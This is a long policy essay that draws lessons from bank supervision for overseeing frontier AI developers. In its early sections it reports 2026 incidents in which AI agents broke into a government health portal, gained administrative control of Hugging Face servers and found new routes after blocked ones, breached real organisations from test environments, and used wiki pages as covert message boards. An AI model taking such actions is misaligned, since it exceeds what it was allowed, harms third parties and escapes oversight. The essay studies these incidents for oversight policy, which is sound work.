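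The agent had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare site, where it retrieved both public and non-public material. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

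Nobody noticed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led the company to search what it described as billions of training and test runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems never flagged the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

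OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australians. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). His remark implies that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. The bank's supervisors had done the same in 2021, when they put off a downgrade by six months to gather evidence. OpenAI's delay left a known weakness open on a government website. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that it was still there, and until then anyone else who found it could have used it.

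The notice went to an email address where members of the public report security problems. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a routine sweep of the inbox. They spent several days checking that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not all know until nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

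The longest part of this lag was the 54 days, counted in Australian dates, that it took to notice the breach, but finding one breach among billions of runs is difficult. The 29 days that then passed before the email are harder to excuse, because writing to a government is easy. The email spent nine more days inside the government because it reached people who checked reports of software flaws, and they treated it as one more report. There was no obvious place to send a first case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system, much as there was none for the message board at OpenAI.

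### Anthropic's test transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and broken into the working systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest breaches to April.

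Almost all of this delay passed before Anthropic noticed the breaches. It announced them on 30 July, by which time the oldest had been in its files for at least three months. The search for them cannot have taken more than nine days, since OpenAI had gone public only on 21 July. Anthropic could have run the same search in May if anyone had thought to. The bank's examiners likewise missed the worst of its liquidity problems for years because they were not looking closely.

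Anthropic was best placed to act, because it held the transcripts. The company that ran the test environment and the organisations that Claude entered might also have spotted the stray traffic. Published accounts of the search do not mention any public authority that knew earlier.

Anthropic deserves some credit for looking for this kind of behaviour and publishing what it found. But its timing suggests that developers looked only after a rival's embarrassment gave them a reason to. Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

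### When the company holds the evidence

A bank supervisor can demand a bank's files before anything has gone wrong, but in these three cases officials and victims depended on the developer to look for problems, understand what it found and report it. Hugging Face is a partial exception because it detected the intruders and shut them out on its own, but it did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI told it.

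The weakness of relying on developers to come forward is that they may stop a problem without telling anyone. This may have happened on a small German wiki, where AI agents had been using pages as another message board. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that outside researchers had concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The researchers inferred this from visitor records, so it remains unclear how much the staff understood. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after the press had covered it. It then said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

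Outsiders sometimes see the evidence first. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents that external partners had found while testing its models. One partner was the British government's AI safety institute, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The institute does research and testing but has no power to order a developer to change anything.

### How far AI could advance during a supervisory delay

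The delays in these three cases lasted weeks or a few months. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 493 days between their liquidity findings of 2 November 2021 and the bank's closure on 10 March 2023. A delay of that length would matter more at an AI developer, because AI systems change much faster than banks do.

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later found doubling times near four months, or about 122 days.

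For a given doubling time, growth during a delay equals two raised to the number of doublings, which is the delay's length divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 196 days, a delay of 493 days contains about 2.5 doublings, which means growth by a factor of a little under six. The table shows the same calculation for some shorter delays.

| Delay | Days | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | Growth if it takes four months | Growth if it takes 89 days |
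|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first sighting to the attack on Hugging Face | 46 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Medicare portal: break-in to OpenAI's email | 83 | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Silicon Valley Bank: liquidity findings to the first downgrade | 288 | 2.8-fold | 5.2-fold | 9.4-fold |
| Silicon Valley Bank: liquidity findings to the failure | 493 | 5.7-fold | 16.6-fold | 46.5-fold |

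Suppose an examiner had recorded a weakness in a model that could handle one-hour tasks. After 493 days, the developer's newest model would handle tasks of nearly six hours at the slowest rate of progress, and tasks longer than a working week at the fastest. The finding might still be correct, but it would describe a system that the developer had long since replaced. Examiners could not keep up with Silicon Valley Bank's growth, even though its assets doubled only about every 15 months.

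These figures need considerable caution. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three results for the one-hour model exceed that limit. The 89-day rate comes from a short and unusually fast period, and nobody knows whether it would hold for another 16 months.

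Task length also does not measure danger. A model that can work for longer can do more good as well as more harm, and the risk depends on what it can reach, what it tends to do and which safeguards are running. The agent that broke into the Medicare site had an ordinary research assignment. If task length rises six-fold, risk could rise by much more or much less than that. The calculation shows only how quickly a supervisor's knowledge might go out of date.

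The top two rows of the table also suggest that model improvement was not the main harm from the 2026 delays. Even at the fastest rate, task length grew by less than half between OpenAI's first sighting and the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' speed once they were loose mattered more. They went from a first foothold on one Hugging Face server to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Slow supervision is therefore risky both because the systems change greatly over a year or more and because an incident can run its course within a day.

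ASPI's news digest *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute have warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it, which would help to test such a claim. No comparable pair of figures exists yet. METR's measure covers building time only indirectly, and the three incidents give a rough idea of checking time.

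### Were these only faulty tests?

There is a reasonable case that the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about the dangers of AI. Developers switch off safeguards in some tests to find out the worst a model can do, and OpenAI stresses that such settings differ from how its public products behave. Some failures were plainly human errors. In one test by the security company Irregular, Willison relates, somebody had left the environment connected to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to match a real website. The model treated the real site as part of the exercise and attacked it. Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". None of these attacks seems to have caused lasting harm, and none compares with the collapse of a bank holding more than 200 billion dollars in assets.

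Misconfiguration explains the Irregular incident well, and perhaps Anthropic's, but it fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. The agents there used a flaw that the software's makers had not known about, and after OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within two days of the service's return. Misconfiguration also fits the Medicare incident poorly, because that agent was not taking a hacking test.

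The lack of harm is also a weak defence of the delays, because the harm at Hugging Face was limited by Hugging Face itself, not by anyone at OpenAI. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece that generally distrusts regulators, compares the agents to a burglar who leaves only muddy footprints but is still a worrying criminal. The piece also raises the possibility that the Medicare agent had only read published information. OpenAI's email, which became public later, largely rules that out, because it reported that the agent had created files on the server, which reading published statistics would not do.

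Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses also hurt nobody while they stayed on paper, which is a further reason not to wait for harm. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, since the agents did serious things and the company responsible had seen milder versions of them for weeks, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a guess.

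The objection is still partly valid, because these incidents are poor evidence about how released models behave with their safeguards on. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate knowing exactly what to look for, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the remedy was fairly ordinary, and the failure was that OpenAI had not applied it to internal research.

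The staff on call are also easier to criticize in hindsight. Large computer systems produce alerts constantly, and most presumably turn out to be harmless. METR has asked developers to log every incident of this kind systematically and to open the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to the news site The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Without such logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June was a rare lapse or the normal way of handling a strange alert.

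## Fixed rules or supervisors' judgement: the evidence from banking

No rule required OpenAI's staff to stop their test on 27 June 2026, or Silicon Valley Bank's examiners to lower its liquidity rating in November 2021. Both groups had to judge how serious the signs were, and both got it wrong. One obvious remedy is to replace such judgements with rules that fix in advance what must happen and when. Bank regulators have combined fixed requirements with examiners' judgement for decades, so their record shows how each one fails.

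### When a legal command gets its content

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. A rule specifies what is acceptable before anyone acts, while a standard leaves an official or a judge to decide afterwards whether what somebody did was acceptable.

American banking law contains both fixed rules and standards that supervisors apply using their judgement. The liquidity coverage ratio is a rule, because a bank can work out for itself whether its ratio is above 100 per cent. A 1966 law that lets agencies order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices is a standard. A bank may have a fair idea of what counts as unsafe, but it finds out for certain only when an examiner objects.

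How detailed a command is does not depend on when its content is decided, though people often confuse the two. A rule can be as crude as a single minimum ratio or run to hundreds of pages. Crude rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct, but so do standards that officials apply crudely. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) concentrates on the work of determining what the law requires. Whoever writes a rule does most of this work once, at the start. Under a standard, every bank has to guess what the law requires and every examiner has to decide afresh. A rule is therefore worth writing for situations that recur often, while a standard suits rare or new ones.

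Supervisors can have discretion even under a fixed rule. A bank that falls below a required ratio has broken a rule, but its supervisor may still be free to choose the response or do nothing. Only a trigger removes that freedom, because it specifies the response as well as the condition.

### What judgement can do that rules cannot

Banks change their behaviour in response to a new rule, but regulators can base the rule only on the old behaviour. Tarullo gives an example from the first international capital rules. These used "risk weights", percentages that determine how much capital a bank must hold against an asset. Credit lines, which are promises to lend, had a weight of zero if they lasted up to a year and 50 per cent if they lasted longer. Banks responded by offering a great many credit lines that lasted just under a year. The zero weight had presumably been based on experience with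 a mixture of short and longer lines, so it now covered a riskier collection.

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, regulators required capital for all committed credit lines. Tarullo has since heard that some banks offer lines that are formally "uncommitted" while informally assuring customers that they will lend the money. Banks do not report these lines to regulators, so only someone inside the bank is likely to notice them.

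Judgement is also useful where nobody knows enough to write a rule. When a bank takes up a new product, regulators may sensibly want to see how the product performs before they set a capital charge, and in the meantime a supervisor can ask how the bank is controlling the risks. Judgement can also lower banks' costs, because regulators who expect evasion and have no supervisors to catch it must set every requirement higher for every bank, including the careful ones.

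Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, defend supervisors' discretion on broader grounds. They start from the fact that the government stands behind the banking system, formally through deposit insurance and informally through rescues. Bankers manage the everyday risks, but the public bears the risks they fail to manage. They argue that the officials who protect the public therefore need some say in how banks manage risk, and that a list of prohibitions written in advance cannot give those officials enough influence.

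On this view, the Federal Reserve is wrong to describe supervision as making sure that banks comply with the rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta call supervision a truce between a system that runs entirely on rules and one in which officials do as they please, and they think each generation has to renegotiate the terms. They also record the main objection. Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in 2020 that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". Supervisors mostly work in secret and under few legal restrictions, so it is hard for a bank to contest their decisions and for the public to learn what was decided. The defence explains why somebody has to exercise judgement over these risks, but a long history alone doesn't show whether supervisors exercise it well.

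### How discretion goes wrong

Discretion allows supervisors to be lenient as well as strict. The classic case is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly for housing, and supervisors left many of them open long after they were insolvent. The economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors had personal reasons to wait, since closing a thrift would show that they had failed and damage their reputations and their chances of a well-paid job afterwards. Meanwhile the losses grew, and taxpayers eventually covered them.

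Tarullo accepts only part of this. Members of Congress had also pressed supervisors not to close thrifts, and ordinary examiners did not decide whether to close them. In their reports on costly failures since 1991, inspectors general have usually blamed examiners for being too soft, so an examiner who worries about reputation now has a reason to be tough.

He also doubts the theory of capture, which holds that officials come to serve the firms they oversee. A bank that hires a former examiner presumably wants a rigorous one. He cites a 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks recruit supervisors for their expertise when enforcement gets tougher, not as a reward for past favours. This makes it less plausible that supervisors trade favours for jobs, but it does not rule out a subtler kind of capture, in which an examiner who spends years at one bank starts to see its problems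 as its managers do.

Political pressure looks like a bigger problem. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to rein in lending against commercial property. Bankers objected, and so did a broad group from both parties in Congress, who complained at a hearing that September that the supervisors would harm growth. Over the next few years more than 500 banks failed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. Almost nobody campaigns for stricter supervision in good times, when borrowers want credit and insured depositors have nothing to fear. A recent study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, which Tarullo cites, found from confidential records that examiners become more permissive during expansions and more conservative after periods of stress. If that is right, supervision is loosest while risks are building up.

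Complaints also push examiners toward leniency. A bank that thinks its examiner is too harsh can appeal to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. But when an examiner misses a problem, nobody outside knows, and the superiors may not know either.

Discretion can also lead supervisors to treat similar banks differently, because supervision depends on the ability and temperament of each bank's examiners. Tarullo reports that some examiners have weakened instructions they disagreed with while claiming to have carried them out.

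Agency leaders try to control all this by setting priorities. Tarullo argues that even when leaders want strict supervision, the dangers they name turn into a checklist. An examiner who works through it has done what the leaders asked and has some protection if the bank later fails. An examiner who neglects an item to pursue an unlisted worry risks a reprimand now, for the chance of averting a failure that probably would not have happened for years, if at all. When Tarullo asked supervisors over the years how they weighed listed priorities against other worries, most gave some version of this reasoning, though he admits that his survey was unscientific.

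Leaders who try to make examiners accountable can discourage them from looking for the unexpected, which is the main reason to have examiners. A checklist also encourages examiners to write up minor faults to show they have been busy. So a bank can be right to complain of petty demands while its supervisors overlook something that could destroy it. That fits Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote far more findings about technology than about interest rates.

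### Silicon Valley Bank, read both ways

The case for blaming the rules starts with a 2018 law that relaxed requirements for many banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size. The bank grew past 200 billion dollars in assets without having to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. It crossed the relevant threshold only in December 2022, when its short-term borrowing grew, and failed before the requirement took effect. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, by Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, examines the law's effects on 91 bank holding companies between 2015 and early 2020. Large banks that the law had freed from some requirements took on more risk afterwards. The relaxation also benefited these banks, which became more profitable and spent less on compliance.

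The capital rules failed in a different way. Congress created the trigger tied to a bank's capital after the savings and loan crisis, to stop supervisors from waiting, but its usefulness depends on how capital is measured. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported equity of $15 billion. With its bonds valued at market prices, that figure would have been minus $3 billion, according to calculations by the economist Andrew Metrick that Tarullo cites. The trigger used the reported measure, which put the bank comfortably above the minimum even though it was insolvent at market prices.

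The capital rules let all but the largest banks exclude losses on their securities from regulatory capital until they sell them. The agencies proposed changing this in July 2023 but never adopted the proposal. They proposed a change again in March 2026, as part of a proposal that Tarullo considers much friendlier to banks overall.

A trigger based on market prices would have gone off at Silicon Valley Bank by the end of 2022 at the latest, but it would have been harder to design than it sounds. When interest rates rise, a bank's bonds lose value, but its deposits become more valuable to it because it usually goes on paying depositors less than the market rate for some time. This gain can offset much of the loss if depositors stay, but at Silicon Valley Bank they left and the bank lost the offset. Anyone writing such a trigger would have to assume in advance how likely depositors are to stay.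 A cautious assumption would have set off the trigger at Silicon Valley Bank, but might also have done so at banks whose depositors would never have run.

The case against the supervisors is simpler. They could act before a bank breached any ratio, because the law lets them object to unsafe practices at a bank that meets every requirement. They could also require a bank to fix its problems before they approved a merger. Tarullo thinks this power is particularly strong, because banks are often in a hurry to complete mergers and will fix a good deal to get one approved. The Federal Reserve Board approved SVB's purchase of Boston Private in 2021 without requiring such fixes.

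One episode fits both readings. By the end of August 2022, the bank was about 18 billion dollars short of its 30-day liquidity requirement. It was apparently breaking a rule, yet supervisors took no action.

Kaplow's question about where a command gets its content helps explain what was wrong with this rule. The regulators left it to the bank's own model to estimate how much cash would leave in 30 days, so the managers could shrink the requirement by changing the model's assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning. The liquidity coverage ratio uses standard assumptions that a bank cannot alter, so the managers could not have shrunk that requirement in the same way. Because the assumptions differ, the 18-billion-dollar shortfall does not show how far the bank would have missed the full ratio, or whether it would have missed it at all.

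This rule also had no fixed consequence. Supervisors considered the breach and took no action. Better rules would therefore have helped most if they had required a specific response to a breach. Otherwise, the same supervisors would have explained away another clear warning.

The failure of judgement seems more serious than the failure of the rules. Supervisors are there to find banks that comply with the rules but are still unsafe, and Silicon Valley Bank was one. Its growth, uninsured deposits and long-dated bonds were all visible, so a good examiner should have seen the danger. But supervisors would have had far less to spot for themselves if the capital figures had included the losses on those bonds.

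### What happens when supervisors disappear

One bank's failure cannot show whether supervision generally works. Comparing closely supervised banks with others is not much help either, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. Economists need a case in which supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies a natural experiment in the savings and loan industry. In September 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for its better transport. The office gave its staff little notice and poor relocation terms, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them by territory.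 Supervision did not recover until early 1986, when other districts lent 250 people for an intensive six-week round of examinations.

Federally chartered thrifts faced the same rules everywhere, so the authors could compare those in the affected district with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. Thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased the share of their assets in risky property lending by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere, on average, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The gap stopped widening when the outside examiners arrived.

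The affected thrifts reported slightly higher capital ratios than the others. They did this with accounting devices, such as counting goodwill and deferred losses. Their core capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts, even as they seemed to be getting safer on the measure that the rules used.

Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of about 5.4 billion dollars to the insurance fund. They call their calculation naive, so these figures are best read as rough estimates. Their main finding, that thrifts took more risk after losing supervision, is better supported. Commercial banks in the same region, which had other supervisors, showed no such change. Oil prices do not seem to explain the increase in risk, since thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring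 Missouri.

The experiment comes unusually close to removing supervisors' judgement while leaving the rules in place. At the time, federally employed examiners checked thrifts' books for technical compliance, while supervisors in the regional office assessed the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed for corrections. The supervisors were the ones who resigned. The experiment does not isolate the effect of their judgement perfectly, because examinations in the district also fell by 28 per cent. The setting was also extreme, since Congress had only just allowed thrifts to make riskier loans and many had hardly any capital to lose.

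Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a smaller change in more ordinary conditions. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. A bank's rank depends partly on which other banks are in its district, so the researchers could match top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower elsewhere. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, more stable results and less sensitivity to downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging because critics of supervision usually assume that safety comes at the expense of growth.

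Other work supports the complaint about unequal treatment. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that banks with a lenient supervisor put off correcting problems until a stricter one arrives. It also found no link between the number of examiners and leniency. This seems to conflict with the experience of the Dallas office, where extra staff made an immediate difference. But the two results may be compatible, because going from two field agents to a full staff is very different from adding a few people to an office that already works.

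Federal Reserve economists wrote the study of the Dallas move, and much research of this kind depends on confidential ratings, so outsiders can seldom check it. Even so, these studies together make it hard to argue that supervision adds nothing to rules. They are less informative about disasters. Tarullo points out that supervision can make banks safer on average and still be too weak to stop a dangerous bank that complies with the rules. He thinks the failure of three of the country's 25 largest banks within weeks suggests that supervision was too weak.

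### Discretion changes with the people who hold it

The Federal Reserve has supervised banks quite differently since 2025, although the laws are much the same. In a June 2025 speech, Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, said examiners should focus on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes and documentation. By October the Federal Reserve was planning to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. In April 2026 an internal memorandum required examiners to get specific approval for "horizontal" reviews, which compare one practice or type of asset across many banks. Tarullo documents these changes up to July 2026 and strongly opposes most of them.

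The OCC and the FDIC went further and proposed a formal definition of "unsafe or unsound" in October 2025. It would generally cover only practices likely to materially harm a bank's financial condition. In Kaplow's terms, the definition would give an old standard more of its content in advance. Banks would know better which practices counted as unsafe or unsound, and examiners would have less room to object to something new.

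The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. A bank must count as "well managed" to do some kinds of business, and it can now do so even if its governance is rated deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank's holding company was in roughly that position in August 2022, when its only failing grade was for governance and supervisors still thought its finances were sound. Under the new system, it would apparently have kept its "well managed" status.

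There is a reasonable argument for the new approach. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank spent too much time on committees and procedures, and an examiner told to look for material financial risk might have gone straight to the bonds. Tarullo himself concedes that complaints about petty demands have some merit. But the most useful warning that supervisors gave the bank, in November 2021, was about its stress tests and its plan for emergency funding. An examiner who first had to show a material financial risk might not have written it, because those are processes and the bank had plenty of cash and rising profits at the time.

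How easily the leaders introduced the new policy matters more here than how good it was. An agency must publish a draft, invite comments and explain its decision before it changes a capital rule, but its leaders can change how closely examiners look by giving a speech, sending a memorandum or asking for more proof before they approve an enforcement action. Tarullo calls this a kind of "stealth deregulation", though banks complain that stricter officials have raised requirements in the same way. Elections can change rules too, as the 2018 law shows, but more slowly and in public.

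Presidents may soon have more influence over this kind of discretion. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC as well. In a separate decision that day, the court indicated that the Federal Reserve was exempt. But legal protection made little difference in practice, because the president's appointees at the agencies were already following his wishes.

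These events also complicate Conti-Brown and Vanatta's defence. They predicted in 2025 that supervision would become more important because courts had stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, which would make regulations easier to challenge. That may still happen, but so far the people in charge have used their discretion to supervise less.

### How reliably must supervisors act?

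Tarullo rejects replacing supervision with much stricter rules, because requirements high enough to make up for the loss would sharply reduce lending or drive it to firms outside the rules. He also considers paying examiners according to the market value of their bank's securities, but market prices cannot reflect what only the examiners know, and a bank may fail years after the person responsible has left. He prefers deadlines for decisions on escalation, though he doubts they would achieve much alone, and hopes AI will eventually help examiners spot what they miss. He concludes that supervision usually works fairly well but will still fail occasionally, sometimes spectacularly.

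An invented example can show what determines how often supervisors' judgement can fail before a fixed trigger becomes the better choice. Five of 100 firms are bad and will cause a disaster unless someone intervenes. A disaster does 100 units of harm, and a needless intervention in a sound firm does 2. For simplicity, the example assumes that a timely intervention in a bad firm always works and does no harm.

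A trigger catches 70 per cent of the bad firms and wrongly hits 15 per cent of the sound ones. On average it misses 1.5 bad firms, at a cost of 150, and disturbs 14.25 sound ones, at a cost of 28.5. The total cost is 178.5.

Supervisors are better judges. They spot 90 per cent of the bad firms and wrongly suspect only 2 per cent of the sound ones. If they always acted in time on their suspicions, the total cost would be 53.8, less than a third of the trigger's. If they never acted, all five disasters would happen, at a cost of 500. In between, the cost falls in a straight line as they act on a larger share of the firms they suspect. The share at which supervisors and the trigger cost the same is therefore:

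break-even share = (cost of never acting − cost of the trigger) ÷ (cost of never acting − cost of always acting)

= (500 − 178.5) ÷ (500 − 53.8) = 321.5 ÷ 446.2 ≈ 72 per cent

Relying on supervisors' judgement costs less than using a cruder, fixed trigger only if supervisors act in time on more than about 72 per cent of the firms they suspect. Below that share, the trigger costs less, even though it misses more bad firms and disturbs over seven times as many sound ones.

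The result depends heavily on how good the trigger is. The next table changes only the share of bad firms that it catches.

| Share of bad firms the trigger catches | Cost of the trigger | Share of suspected firms on which supervisors must act in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 378.5 | 27% |
| 50% | 278.5 | 50% |
| 70% | 178.5 | 72% |
| 90% | 78.5 | 94% |

Supervisors would have to act with almost no delay to do better than a fixed rule based on a measurement that tracks the danger closely. But even hesitant supervisors are worth having when the measurement tracks the danger badly, as reported capital did at Silicon Valley Bank.

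Real triggers would probably do worse over time than the one in the example. Firms in the example do not adapt, whereas banks learned to write credit lines of just under a year. Officials in the example also never excuse a firm that sets off the trigger, but the events of August 2022 suggest that real officials might. The record of failed banks cannot show how often supervisors act in time, or therefore whether they would reach the break-even share.

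Regulators can combine a fixed rule with supervisors' judgement. Suppose they keep the original trigger and have supervisors watch the firms that do not set it off. If the supervisors are as good at spotting trouble at these firms as at any others, but act in time on only half of the firms they suspect, the total cost is about 113, compared with 178.5 for the trigger alone and about 277 for the same supervisors alone.

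This gain depends on supervisors staying alert when the trigger has not gone off. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, warned in its October 2023 report on the bank failures, which Tarullo quotes, that rules can give supervisors "false comfort". If supervisors relax because a firm has not set off the trigger, they will overlook the firms that the trigger misses, and combining the trigger with their judgement will work little better than the trigger alone.

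## Rules, discretionary powers and outside evaluators at AI companies

Bank regulators already have many rules and wide discretion, so they can argue about the right mixture. Overseers of AI companies have much less of either. The rules in force in 2026 mostly required developers to disclose information, and hardly any official could order a developer to stop. The table shows who could compel what in December 2026.

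| Authority | What it can require | Rule or discretion | Information, penalty or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Documents, access to general-purpose models, measures against serious risks, withdrawal of a model from the EU market | Rules set the duties; the Commission has discretion over how to enforce them | Information; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher; a stop on sales in the EU |
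| California, under its 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | Rule, though the attorney general chooses whether to sue | Information; penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Rule, with the same choice for the attorney general | Information; penalties of up to 1 million dollars, or 3 million for repeat violations |
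| White House, under its September 2026 accord on "super intelligence" | Nothing; the companies that signed made promises, including to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Neither | None |

The Commission has by far the strongest powers, but they apply to models on the European market. It can order a company to withdraw a model from sale there, but it has no direct way to halt a training run in California.

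California's law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them decide most of the content. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy this law and keeps another as its real policy. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Silicon Valley Bank had similar freedom when it used its own model to determine how much cash it needed.

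New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which employs bank examiners and closed Signature Bank in March 2023. The department can close a state-chartered bank, but the state's RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over an AI company.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills proposes barring developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would collect regular reports, ask for more information where something worried them and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

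This scheme is based on a rule but leaves nearly everything else to officials' discretion. Wills prefers this because the worst risks are still speculative and detailed requirements would soon be out of date. But in his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

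The failure of Silicon Valley Bank casts doubt on the last of these conditions. Its supervisors had the access to information and the authority to act on it that Wills considers essential. His list of drawbacks includes arbitrary decisions, excessive zeal, deference to industry, uncertainty for companies and the risk that hackers will target the information supervisors hold, but it omits slowness, which was the main failing in 2023.

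There is also a case for giving each developer a permanent team of supervisors instead of sending inspectors at intervals. Developers can prepare for a fixed schedule and a standard form much more easily than for an official who may ask for anything. They also concentrate their safety tests around releases, but some of the worst risks could arise earlier, when a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research. Permanent teams would be affordable because there are only a handful of frontier developers. However, officials who spend years with one company are easier to win over, and they still depend on the company to sort most of what they read.

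In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles and have regulators closely watch how developers apply them. Governments would build expertise in the meantime, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time. They argue that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write good detailed rules. This seems right about technical requirements, such as which tests a model must pass, but less convincing about procedure. A government can decide who must respond to a safety finding, and by when, long before anyone agrees on what a safe model looks like.

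Dario Amodei's second essay on slowing AI progress, published on 30 November 2026, has more detail than anything the other large developers have proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

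1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a model's alignment (whether it does what its makers intend), monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
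3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to give outsiders employee-like access.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing. An agency would set thresholds of capability. Developers could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei suggests no values.

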